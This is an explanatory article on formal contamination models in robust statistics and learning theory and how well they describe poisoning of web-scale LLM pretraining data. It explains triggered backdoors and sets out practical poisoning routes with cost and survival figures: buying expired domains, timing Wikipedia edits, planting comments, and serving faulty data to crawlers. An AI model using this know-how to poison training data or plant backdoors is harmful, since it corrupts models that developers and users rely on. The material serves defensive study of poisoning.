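# Which formal contamination models fit attacks on large-scale pretraining data

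## What is a contamination model, and how is a language model pretrained?

A contamination model formally specifies what an attacker may change in the data a computer program learns from, how much they may change, what they know, and what counts as harm. Statisticians wrote the first such models to study how far a few bad records could throw off an estimate such as an average. Machine learning researchers adopted them because a program that learns from examples can also learn from bad ones. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from text that strangers have put on the web, and some of those strangers may want to influence what the models learn.

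In work on language models, "contamination" has a second, more common meaning. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "data contamination" for the leakage of test questions into the training data, which lets a model score well on questions it has already seen. This can happen without an attacker. From here on, "contamination" has only its statistical sense.

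### From web pages to a trained model

Pretraining is the first and longest phase of building a language model. Most companies don't publish how they prepare their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives document counts for each step of preparing the data for its models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

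They began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a non-profit collection of copied web pages. Filters removed spam, adult sites, very short and very long pages, repetitive text and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Deduplication then removed exact copies, near copies and long passages that recur across pages, which left 9.7 billion, or about one in 26 of the original documents. Where several pages were nearly identical, the team kept the one with the latest crawl date. An attacker's pages go through the same steps, so the number that reaches training can be much smaller than the number on the web.

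The developers next mix the sources, deciding how much of the training text each should supply. A source is a website, domain or dataset that provides many documents and that they can trust or control as a unit. Ettinger and colleagues sorted their web pages into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, and trained many small models on different mixtures to predict which would work best. They dropped low-grade pages and allowed the best ones to appear up to seven times. The final mix held 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 3.87 billion documents, or about 1,500 tokens per document. Web pages made up 76.1% of the tokens, academic PDFs 13.6% and computer code 6.9%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supplied 0.04%.

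These weights are usually shares of tokens, but a training program draws whole documents, so the weights have to be converted. In the smaller training run that *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents in full, the program draws a document from a source with probability proportional to the source's token share divided by its average document length. If two sources have equal shares and one has documents ten times as long, the program draws from that one a tenth as often. It then joins the documents end to end, with a separator between them, and cuts the stream into windows of 4,096 tokens, so the end of one document can serve as context for the beginning of the next. The Chinese company DeepSeek prevents this in its own models by masking each sample from its neighbours, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). A training example can therefore be defined in more than one way, but for web text the document is the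 natural unit because it is what an author publishes.

During pretraining, the model assigns a probability, at each position in the text, to every token that could come next. Training changes the parameters a little at a time to raise the probability of the token that does come next. Formally, it maximises the sum of log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ) over all positions i, where uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the length of the context and Θ stands for the parameters. Nobody needs to label the data, because the correct answer at each position is the token that follows in the text. The formula is the same for a careful encyclopedia entry and a page that somebody wrote to mislead.

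The pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, and post-training is meant to fix that. Ettinger and colleagues first ran two short extra stages on selected data, one with 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and questions with answers. They then fine-tuned the model on example responses, trained it to prefer better answers to worse ones, and finished with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and is rewarded for good ones. For the 32-billion-parameter model, this post-training took about nine days, compared with about 47 days for everything before it. Newer models follow a similar order. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of other models.

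### Twenty tokens per parameter

Training a language model takes roughly 6 × P × D arithmetic operations for P parameters and D tokens, so a fixed computing budget allows either a large model trained on little text or a small one trained on a lot. To find the best compromise, Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They found that, for each budget, the prediction error was lowest at some middle size. As the budget grew, the best P and the best D grew at about the same rate as each other. This led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. They estimated that a model with 1 billion parameters should get 20.2 billion tokens, and one with 10 billion should get 205.1 billion. They tested the idea by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and people still call a corpus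 with this ratio of tokens to parameters "Chinchilla-optimal".

The ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter is only a rule of thumb. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, and refitted the data under three interpretations of them. The ratio stayed near 20 each time. *Skaling* (2026) uses other training runs and finds that the best ratio falls as computing budgets grow. At 2 × 10²⁵ operations, its estimate is 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, while the Chinchilla formula gives about 380.

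Developers often ignore the rule because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which van Duijn and colleagues calculate as about 1,875 per parameter. According to *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, recent models with downloadable weights had about 20 times more data per parameter by August 2025 than the rule suggests. Many current models also use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, so the ratio depends on which parameters are counted. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which is about 21 per parameter or about 670 per active parameter.

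In the study of poisoning, the rule is mainly useful for estimating the size of a model's corpus from the size of the model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) followed it in the main experiments of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, up to 260 billion tokens for 13 billion parameters. Under the rule, an attacker who must supply 0.1% of the tokens needs about 20 million of them against a model with 1 billion parameters, and about 205 million against a model ten times as large. The longer training runs now common raise both numbers.

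### Poisoning, triggers and backdoors

Poisoning means changing the training data to change what a model learns. A poisoned document is a training document that an attacker wrote or altered for this purpose.

Targeted poisoning causes a model to make an error on one chosen input, or on a narrow group of inputs, and leaves its other behavior unchanged. For example, suppose that a leek won the 2019 vegetable show in the invented village of Little Marrow, and a prankster publishes pages saying that a turnip won. The prank is a case of targeted poisoning if these pages end up in a training corpus and the finished model answers "a turnip" when someone asks what won.

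A more ambitious prankster might want the model to praise turnips in conversations on any subject, but only when the user's message contains the words "seven green kettles". This phrase is the trigger, and the behaviour that appears only when it is present is a backdoor. A trigger can also be a pattern in an image, a style of writing or a circumstance. Suppose testers add this phrase to 200 unrelated questions and 170 of the answers praise turnips. The attack success rate, the fraction of triggered tests in which the model shows the behaviour the attacker wanted, is 85%.

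That number alone does not establish a backdoor, since a model that always praised turnips would score 100%. In an experiment where the trigger was supposed to switch the model from English to German, Souly and colleagues therefore also measured how often the model stayed in English without the trigger, and how often it did so with a similar-looking one. A model with a precise backdoor scores high on both. Such a backdoor also tends to escape ordinary testing, because ordinary test questions don't contain the trigger.

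Some poisoning is less selective. In their survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) place backdoors at one end of a range and label flipping at the other. In label flipping, an attacker attaches wrong labels to training examples, such as "dog" to pictures of cats, to make the model worse overall.

### The five parts of a contamination model

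To prove anything about such attacks one has to fix the rules. A contamination model does so in five parts.

The first is the kind of change an attacker can make. They may be able to add, delete, replace or relabel examples. Putting up a new web page adds an example, while editing an existing page replaces one. Relabelling works differently in pretraining. In a set of labelled pictures, the label is separate from the picture, but in running text each token is both the correct prediction at its own position and part of the input at later ones, so changing it changes both.

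A contamination model must also specify the size of the attacker's budget and the unit used to measure it. Let N be the number of examples in the training set and m the number that the attacker has written or altered. (Papers on scaling use N for the number of parameters.) The contaminated share is η = m/N. A contamination model can cap η, m, or the number of sources the attacker controls. The unit can matter a good deal because one source may hold five documents or five million, and a share of documents differs from a share of tokens whenever the attacker's pages are longer or shorter than average. Filtering and repetition also change the number of poisoned examples between the web and the model, so m must be counted in the training set itself.

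Third, a contamination model specifies what the attacker knows. This can range from seeing all the clean data and the training procedure before choosing what to change, to writing a few pages without knowing what else is in the corpus. Li and colleagues use the standard labels, calling an attacker white-box if it has full knowledge of the model, black-box if it can only send the model queries, and grey-box if it has partial knowledge, for instance of the training data. Assuming a well-informed attacker is the cautious choice, since a defence that holds against one also holds against an ignorant one with the same powers. However, the resulting theorem may be much more pessimistic than the situation warrants.

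Which of the turnip pranks count as harmful depends on the definition of harm. A common choice is average error, the expected error on inputs drawn from the clean distribution, meaning the inputs that occur without an attacker. The false show result barely raises average error, because hardly anyone asks about Little Marrow, and neither does the backdoor if nobody writes about seven green kettles by chance. Other definitions use the error on one chosen input, or the attack success rate.

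Last comes the guarantee. Write S for the clean training set, A(S) for the model that a training procedure A makes from it, and B(S) for the collection of all training sets that the attacker could produce from S within the budget. A typical guarantee then reads

harm(A(S′)) ≤ ε for every S′ in B(S),

where ε is some tolerable level. The word "every" does most of the work. It covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which no amount of testing can do. In exchange, guarantees come with conditions. Some hold only with high probability over the draw of the clean data, some only for simple kinds of model, and some show that a good training procedure exists without giving one that a developer could afford to run. Experiments come at the inequality from the other side: a single poisoned training set that does serious harm is enough to rule out the guarantee for that procedure and that budget.

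### A thousand documents in a billion

The choice of unit matters a lot, as a hypothetical corpus shows. The corpus has N = 1,000,000,000 documents of 1,500 tokens each, or 1.5 trillion tokens in total. At 20 tokens per parameter, that would suit a model with 75 billion parameters. If the prankster contributes m = 1,000 documents of the same length, the contaminated share is η = 0.000001, or 0.0001%.

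This is a tiny share of the corpus. If every document is given any score between 0 and 1, replacing a thousand documents changes the average score over the corpus by at most one millionth. A developer who thinks only about shares would have little reason to worry.

The same thousand documents make up a much larger share of the pages on their subject. If 40 honest pages mention the vegetable show, the prankster has written 1,000 of the 1,040 pages about it, or 96%. If nobody else has written "seven green kettles", the prankster has written every page with that phrase. If training adjusts the parameters after each batch of 2,000 documents, it makes 500,000 adjustments in all. With the documents in random order, nearly every poisoned one lands in a different batch, so close to a thousand adjustments use one.

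Suppose the corpus grows tenfold with more text of the same kind, but the prankster adds nothing. Then m is still 1,000, and the share η drops to a tenth of what it was. The number of honest pages about the show rises to 400, so the prankster's share of that subject falls to 71%. For the phrase about the kettles, the prankster's share remains 100%.

A larger corpus counts as safer under a model that caps the share η, but not under one that caps the number m. Souly and colleagues found that a near-constant number of documents was enough to plant a backdoor across the sizes they tried, which is evidence against using the share to set the budget for that kind of attack. Even with the right budget, a model can still be wrong about the attacker's knowledge or measure the wrong harm. Which combination of changes, budget, knowledge, harm and guarantee matches the attacks that people can carry out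 on web text?

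## What do models based on a share of the data assume, and what do they guarantee?

Most classical contamination models cap the share η of the data that an attacker controls. They differ in what the attacker sees before acting and in whether the attacker can remove clean examples as well as add bad ones.

### Huber contamination and the length of leeks

The oldest of these models comes from a 1964 paper by the Swiss statistician Peter Huber. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits that paper with the first general mathematical definitions of what it means for a statistical model to be approximately valid. In Huber contamination, every example is an independent draw from the mixture

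P = (1 − η)D + ηQ,

where D is the clean distribution and Q is any distribution the attacker likes. It is as if someone tossed a biased coin for each example, taking it from D with probability 1 − η and from Q with probability η. The attacker has to choose Q before the draw, so they can't react to the sample. They can add bad examples but can't pick out good ones to remove.

Suppose a vegetable show has measured 990 leeks, whose lengths follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. Someone adds ten false records, so η is 1%. The mean of the 1,000 records rises to 59.5 cm if each false leek is 10 metres long, and to about 100 metres if each is 10 kilometres long. Because the false lengths can be arbitrarily large, ten records can move the mean by any amount.

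The median hardly moves. Without the false records, it lies halfway between the 495th and 496th leeks in order of length. With ten giants at the top of the list, it lies halfway between the 500th and 501st, five places further up. Most leeks are close to the middle length, so moving five places changes the median by only about 0.06 cm. The change is the same whether the giants are 10 metres or 10 kilometres long.

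For any η below one half, the exact shift is t standard deviations, where t solves (1 − η)Φ(t) = 1/2 and Φ(t) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point t standard deviations above its mean. For η = 1%, t = 0.0127, which is a shift of 0.063 cm. For small η, t is about 1.25η. In a sample this small, the prank would be hard to distinguish from chance, since the choice of which leeks to measure typically moves the median by about 0.2 cm. With 100,000 records, of which 1,000 are false, chance moves the median by only 0.02 cm, but the prankster still moves it by 0.063 cm.

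### Malicious and nasty noise

Computer scientists reached a similar model from another direction. Valiant (1985), in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, introduced malicious noise into the theory of learning from labelled examples. There is a true rule c, which gives every input x a label c(x), and the learner has to find a rule that agrees with it on most inputs. Each training example is

- a clean pair (x, c(x)), with x drawn from D, with probability 1 − η
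- any pair (x′, y′) that the attacker chooses, with probability η.

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li assumed an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows the true rule, the clean distribution and the learner's current internal state. Unlike the attacker in Huber's model, this attacker can adapt to what has happened so far, but can still write only the examples selected at random.

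Kearns and Li proved that, under very weak conditions on the set of possible rules, no learner can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η), however much data or time it has. As they put it, 90% accuracy requires less than about 10% bad data. Suppose a program is learning to tell root vegetables from others, an attacker controls 1% of its data (η = 1%), and one clean example in 99 is a kohlrabi. Out of 10,000 examples, about 9,900 are clean, and 100 of these are kohlrabi with the correct label. The attacker uses all 100 of their own examples for kohlrabi with the wrong label. The program now has 100 kohlrabi labelled "root" and 100 labelled "not a root", and it would have the same data if the other label were correct. Whichever label it chooses, it is wrong about every kohlrabi in one of these two cases. Its error in that case is 1/99, which equals η/(1 − η).

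The attacker in this example follows a fixed plan and reacts to nothing, so the same limit applies to labelled data under Huber contamination.

*PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999) gives the attacker more power. The attacker sees the whole clean sample and then picks which examples to replace. The number of replacements is random and averages ηN. The paper proves that no learner can guarantee an error below 2η for any non-trivial set of rules. This time kohlrabi can be twice as common. If 200 of 10,000 clean examples are kohlrabi, the attacker changes the labels of 100, and the program again has 100 of each kind. It may therefore be wrong about 2% of all vegetables. The limit is about twice as high because each change adds a wrong example and removes a right one.

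Given enough data, choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples brings the error rate as close to 2η as one likes. The true rule disagrees only with examples that the attacker changed, at most about ηN of them, so the chosen rule disagrees with no more than that. It may also be wrong about the ηN clean examples that the attacker removed, for a total of at most about 2ηN mistakes on the original clean sample. The share of mistakes on new inputs will be similar if the sample is large and the set of rules has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. However, searching through all the rules can take impractically long.

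Both limits assume that the learner always gives the same answer for the same input. A program that tossed a coin for each kohlrabi would be wrong about only half of them, whichever case was true. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, designed randomized learners that reach the best possible error rates. The rate is half of η/(1 − η) under malicious noise and 1.5η under nasty noise, which falls to η if the learner knows the clean distribution. Blanc notes that a deterministic rule can do about as well when no single input is common. That case may be more relevant to long documents, which seldom recur word for word after deduplication. Randomness reduces the error by only a constant factor, so the error still grows in proportion to η when η is small.

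### Which attackers are stronger?

The total variation distance between two distributions, d_TV(P, D), is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. In total-variation contamination, the attacker replaces D with any distribution P such that d_TV(P, D) ≤ η, and the learner receives independent draws from P. The attacker must still choose P before the sample is drawn, but can make some kinds of example rarer as well as others more common. Huber contamination is a special case, because the mixture (1 − η)D + ηQ is always within total variation distance η of D.

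Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) define strong contamination in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*. N examples are drawn from the distribution D, and the attacker inspects them all and replaces up to ηN of them with anything they like. For labelled data, this is the same as nasty noise, except that strong contamination sets a fixed cap on the number of changes.

| Model | When the attacker decides | Which clean examples they can remove |
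|---|---|---|
| Huber | before the draw | none of their choosing |
| Total variation | before the draw | kinds of example, by making them rarer |
| Malicious noise | during the draw, knowing what came earlier | none of their choosing |
| Nasty noise, strong contamination | after seeing the whole clean sample | any, up to about ηN |

The strong attacker can imitate all the others. To imitate Huber's, they toss the biased coin for each clean example and replace the chosen ones with draws from Q. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) gives a similar procedure for total variation. It deletes examples where D has too much probability and adds them where D has too little. The number of changes varies by chance, so the paper's version of the strong attacker has a random budget too. The variation is small. If the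 average is 1,000 changes, the standard deviation is about 32.

Malicious noise and total variation are harder to rank. Of the two, only malicious noise lets the attacker adapt to earlier examples, and only total variation lets the attacker choose what to remove. Under either model, the attacker can do anything Huber's attacker can.

In the leek example, a strong attacker who sees 1,000 clean records can delete the ten shortest leeks and add ten giants. This moves the median up by ten places, or about 0.13 cm, instead of the five places it would move if the attacker could only add leeks.

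The gap between malicious and nasty noise is typically a factor of two when the learner has unlimited time, but it can be much wider for algorithms that must run in a reasonable time. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, found that this depends on whether the learner must handle every possible clean distribution. If it must, an efficient learner with error e under malicious noise can be used to build an efficient one with error of about e(1 − η) + η under nasty noise. Setting e = η/(1 − η) gives 2η, as before.

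If the learner only has to handle one known distribution, the gap between the rates of malicious and nasty noise it can tolerate may be arbitrarily large. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, for any ratio r there is a learning problem that an efficient algorithm can solve with malicious noise at some rate η, while no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy with nasty noise at rate η/r. Blanc and colleagues built these problems from cryptographic functions for the proof, so they are weak evidence about text. But they show that letting the attacker see the data first can lower the tolerable noise rate by more than a factor of two.

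An attacker who publishes pages for a crawler to collect is closest to Huber's attacker, because they add text without seeing the rest of the corpus. An attacker who edits existing pages also removes clean text. A guarantee against the strong attacker covers both, as long as η is the right budget.

### The trouble with many dimensions

The median works well for a list of lengths, but machine learning usually deals with lists of vectors. The median can be extended to vectors with d coordinates by taking the median of each coordinate separately. If the attacker's points are extreme in every coordinate, each median is wrong by about η standard deviations. By Pythagoras's theorem, the estimate is then about η√d standard deviations from the true mean. With 1% contamination and 10,000 dimensions, a shift of 0.0127 in each coordinate puts the estimate 1.27 standard deviations from the true mean.

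Removing outliers first doesn't solve this. In a d-dimensional normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction, a typical point lies about √d from the mean, or 100 units away when d is 10,000. An attacker can put bad points at the same distance, all in the same direction. None is unusually far from the mean, but if they make up 1% of the data, they shift the sample mean by about 1 unit.

Statisticians have long had an estimator, the Tukey median, that avoids the factor √d. It considers how the points look from every direction, and its error for normal data is proportional to η. But computing it is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a fast method that always works. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a slower, related estimator that checks a number of directions exponential in d. If that number were 2ᵈ, 100 dimensions would require about 10³⁰ directions. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions)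 Can Be Practical* (2017) describes this conflict between robustness and computing time as a long-standing worry in the field that doesn't arise in one dimension.

### The spectral filter

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues found a way around the conflict in 2016 by looking for bad points that pull in the same direction, since points that pull in different directions largely cancel out.

Suppose again that the clean data are normal with variance 1 in every direction. If a share η of bad points moves the sample mean by δ in some direction, those points must lie, on average, about δ/η from the true mean in that direction. They add about η(δ/η)² = δ²/η to the variance there. With η = 1%, moving the mean by 1 adds 100 to a variance that should be 1. Moving it by 0.1 adds 1, which is still easy to detect. Moving it by 0.01 adds only 0.01, but a shift that small does little damage.

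In the version that Diakonikolas and Kane present, the filter works like this:

1. Discard any points that are absurdly far from the rest.
2. Compute the mean of the remaining points and their covariance matrix, which gives the variance in every direction. The matrix's top eigenvector is the direction with the largest variance.
3. If that variance is close to 1, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean along that direction. Find a distance beyond which there are several times as many points as a normal distribution allows, and remove those points.
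5. Go back to step 2.

Diakonikolas and Kane prove that, if the clean sample is large enough and η is small enough, a suitable distance always exists in step 4, and fewer than a third of the points removed there are clean. Each round therefore leaves a cleaner set, and the process must end because every round removes something. Some bad points may survive, but they can't have moved the mean far, because no direction has enough extra variance for that.

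The attacker may also have deleted clean points, so the proof requires the clean sample to be stable, meaning that its mean and variance stay nearly right in every direction after any small share of its points is removed. A random sample from a normal distribution is very likely to be stable if it has at least a constant multiple of d/η² points. For data with heavier tails, Diakonikolas and Kane use a randomised filter, which removes the most extreme points with probabilities that grow with the square of their distance along the suspicious direction.

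The table gives the error, measured as distance from the true mean, at two levels of contamination. It leaves out constant factors. The data are scaled so that the clean data have a variance of 1, or at most 1, in each direction.

| Clean data | Error | η = 1% | η = 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, best possible | η | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Normal, with the filter | η√log(1/η) | 0.021 | 0.0000037 |
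| Any with bounded covariance, with the filter | √η | 0.1 | 0.001 |

None of these errors depends on d. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and covariance, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm can recover the distribution to within a total variation distance of order η·log^(3/2)(1/η), using a number of samples of order d²/η², up to logarithmic factors.

Lai, Rao and Vempala published another efficient method in the same year. Their method first removes extreme outliers. At least half of the directions must then have nearly the same variance as clean data, so the sample mean is reliable there. The method repeats the process in the other half until few dimensions are left. For normal data under Huber contamination, its error has an extra factor of √log d compared with the filter's. At 10,000 dimensions this factor is about 3, whereas √d is 100.

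Whether the small gap between the first two rows of the table can be closed depends on the attacker. Diakonikolas and Kane report that a more elaborate filter reaches an error proportional to η when the attacker can only add points. Under strong contamination, the gap provably remains for any efficient algorithm that learns about the data only through estimated averages, as most known methods do.

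### Why more data doesn't remove the error

Without an attacker, an estimate of a mean can be made as accurate as one likes by enlarging the sample. When a fixed share of the data is contaminated, the error eventually stops shrinking, because distributions with different means can produce the same contaminated data, and a larger sample doesn't help to tell them apart.

Suppose that the true mean length of leeks is either 50 cm or 50.127 cm. The two normal curves overlap almost completely, and the total variation distance between them is about 1%. An attacker with η = 1% can fill in the difference. If the true mean is 50 cm, they add records where the other curve is higher, and if it is 50.127 cm, they add them where the first curve is higher. In symbols, they choose Q₁ and Q₂ so that

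(1 − η)D₁ + ηQ₁ = (1 − η)D₂ + ηQ₂.

The records then follow the same distribution in both cases, so no one can tell which mean is right, even from a billion records. Any single estimate must be wrong by at least 0.063 cm in one of the cases. Huber's attacker could push the median no further than that, so no estimator has a better worst case here.

The error is larger for bounded covariance because the clean data can follow a wider range of distributions. One per cent of the genuine points might lie 10 standard deviations from the rest. This is compatible with a variance of about 1, and these points shift the mean by 0.1, which is √η for η = 0.01. The learner can't distinguish such a group, which should count towards the mean, from one that an attacker added. Without a bound on the variance, the group could be any distance away, and the error would have no limit.

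### Where web text strains the assumptions

All of these guarantees need some description of clean data. The filter, for example, compares the tails of the data with those of a known kind of distribution. Web text mixes languages, subjects and styles in proportions that depend on the crawl and on the developer's choices, so a group of unusual documents may be an attack or a legitimate forum about a niche hobby.

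The guarantees also require an upper limit on η. Kearns and Li give their learner this limit as an input because they don't expect anyone to know the exact rate. For web text, even the limit is a guess, because nobody has counted the poisoned pages and one person may control thousands of pages. This is a reason to consider models that count corrupted sources instead.

The amount of data required is a further difficulty. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that a robust estimator of the mean can be a building block for training any program that minimises an average loss, which includes language models. Each training step averages the gradients of many examples. A gradient is a vector that gives the direction in which to change every parameter, so its number of dimensions, d, equals the number of parameters in the model. For data with bounded covariance, the theorem requires about d/η examples,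 ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With a billion parameters and one poisoned document in a million, that is 10¹⁵ examples, a million times the number of documents in the hypothetical corpus of a billion.

The simpler bounds are more reassuring about average error. If the prankster contributes 1,000 documents to that corpus and the learner is a classifier with a small enough VC dimension, the limit for nasty noise is an average error of 2η, or two mistakes per million inputs. The previous theorems limit a distance between parameters instead. A backdoor with a rare trigger may succeed even when both the average error and that distance are small.

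## Who can put text into a web corpus, and can a model of sources describe it?

Anyone can publish a web page, but it enters the training data only if a crawler copies it and the developer's filters keep it. Since 2023, several groups have measured how far an outsider's text can get through these steps.

### Expired domains and timed edits

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could get chosen content into a dataset without guessing which pages a crawler would visit.

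One attack works against datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the content. LAION-400M, for example, gives the addresses and captions of about 400 million images, and users must download the images themselves. If a website's domain name expires, someone else can buy it and put different images at the listed addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or of COYO-700M, a similar dataset. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and by the day it was released, $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of it.

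To see what this could do, they replaced 1,000 images for each of ten target labels in a private copy of LAION-400M, then trained a model that matches images with text. For six of the ten labels, the model wrongly gave the chosen image that label. They also looked for domains where both the owner and the images had changed, and found no sign that anyone had used the method maliciously.

An attacker can also target the periodic Wikipedia snapshots that developers train on, which follow a predictable schedule. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a bad edit made just before a snapshot stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of edit records that an attacker could alter 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot. Their estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits, and they expect that bans and limits on editing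 would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) used the 6.5% to estimate that an attacker could poison 0.27% of a whole corpus through Wikipedia. The estimate puts Wikipedia at 4.3% of Dolma, the corpus behind the first OLMo models. The 4.3% seems to be a mistake, because *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) lists 4.3 *billion* tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks out of 3,059 billion, which is 0.14%. If the altered articles are of average length, they make up about 0.009% of the corpus, a thirtieth of the published figure. That is still about 400,000 articles, so the attack is small under a model that caps the share η but large under one that caps the count m.

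Carlini and colleagues proposed a defence against each method. For lists of addresses, the maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash of every file, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. Users then discard any file that doesn't match its hash. This is secure, but it also discards images that have only been resized. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched. For Wikipedia, the curators could copy articles in random order, or hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Holding it for a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

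In response, the maintainers of six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, now provide hashes, and the most popular download program can check them. But the check is optional, and three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes.

### Comments and Poison Fountain

Both of these methods need a source that the attacker knows developers will use. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a less targeted approach, in which outsiders comment on other people's pages. They checked 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4%. They then replaced the comments in their saved copies with test text and ran the pages through the public tools behind Olmo 3. Plain-text extraction kept 71.9% of the test comments, and the filters kept 5.5% of those. Multiplying the three percentages gives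 a 0.13% chance that a comment aimed at a random page ends up in the corpus.

If an attacker left comments on 1,000 crawled pages that accept them, about 40 of the comments would survive. The true number may be lower, since some sites block automated posting in ways that a saved page doesn't reveal. The same analysis ruled out text in automated advertisements, because Common Crawl saves a page before its advertisements load.

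Propagandists already publish in bulk for human readers, and a crawler could collect that text whether or not anyone intended it to. Graf and colleagues compare mass commenting with the networks of automated accounts that spread low-credibility stories on social media. This comparison concerns how to distribute text and is not evidence that a real campaign has changed a model.

Their evidence of an effect comes from a controlled experiment in which they trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of the tokens, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the gap fell from 19 percentage points to 2.6.

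Poison Fountain is an open attempt to damage models. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that it began in January 2026 and offers website owners an endless supply of faulty training data to serve to AI crawlers. Its anonymous founders regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and say they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

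In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 samples of this data, checked 322 by hand, and found false facts, broken logic or misused programming tools in 68% of those. Even so, 93.6% of the code samples passed the filters of a public pipeline for code, about the same as for real code (95.0%). But in Common Crawl's six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, the team found only 14 Poison Fountain documents, all from the project's own address. They found 495 documents from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of generated pages, and one of its pages had reached FineWeb, a public pretraining corpus. AI companies don't publish what their own crawlers collect, so they may hold more. None of these measurements shows an effect on a trained model.

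### What reaches the training run

Filtering and repetition both affect the poison count m. Suppose an attacker publishes M documents, and that document i survives crawling and filtering with probability qᵢ and then appears rᵢ times in training. The expected poison count is

q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + … + q_M r_M.

Dolma's first filtering stage removed 84.2% of the Common Crawl text by size. If filters removed clean and poisoned text at the same rate, m would fall but the share η would stay the same. But the removal rate depends on the kind of poison. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two thirds of false claims.

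Deduplication reduces identical pages to one, but a developer may then repeat that page in the training data. *K2-V2* (2025) uses a large number of copies as an indirect sign of quality. Its recipe repeats a web document three times if the document had two to five copies, and up to ten times if it had more than a thousand. Under this recipe, 500 identical pages would count as eight.

Mixture weights have a similar effect. Ettinger and colleagues drew a mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion. If a source makes up 0.1% of such a pool and the developer gives it 0.3% of the mix, each of its documents appears twice on average, since 0.3/0.1 × 6/9 = 2. The attacker usually doesn't know these weights, which the developer may choose long after the crawl.

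### What should a realistic model assume?

Attackers on the web mostly add text. They can replace existing text by editing Wikipedia or buying a domain, but to delete a page they would need access to an honest person's site. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) lists deletion as an area that needs more research. Honest owners withdraw far more text, which raises the attacker's share of what is left. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues note that more than 28% of the most actively maintained sources in one well-known corpus shut out AI crawlers completely between 2023 and 2024.

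An attacker can also read about public filters and test them, but can't see the rest of the corpus, the final mixture or the order of training. This is close to Huber contamination, except that Huber's bad examples are scattered independently through the data, while real ones come in clumps, because the owner of a domain controls all of its pages but none on other domains. A model that limits the number of sources an attacker controls therefore makes sense. Comments are an exception, since an attacker can use them to put a little poison on many honest sites.

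### Websites as batches

Qiao and Valiant (2017) give one such model in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*. Their example is a phone keyboard that learns which words people type after a given phrase. Each person supplies too little data to learn from alone, and some may want to sabotage the result. A language model also predicts the next word, so websites can take the place of people in this example.

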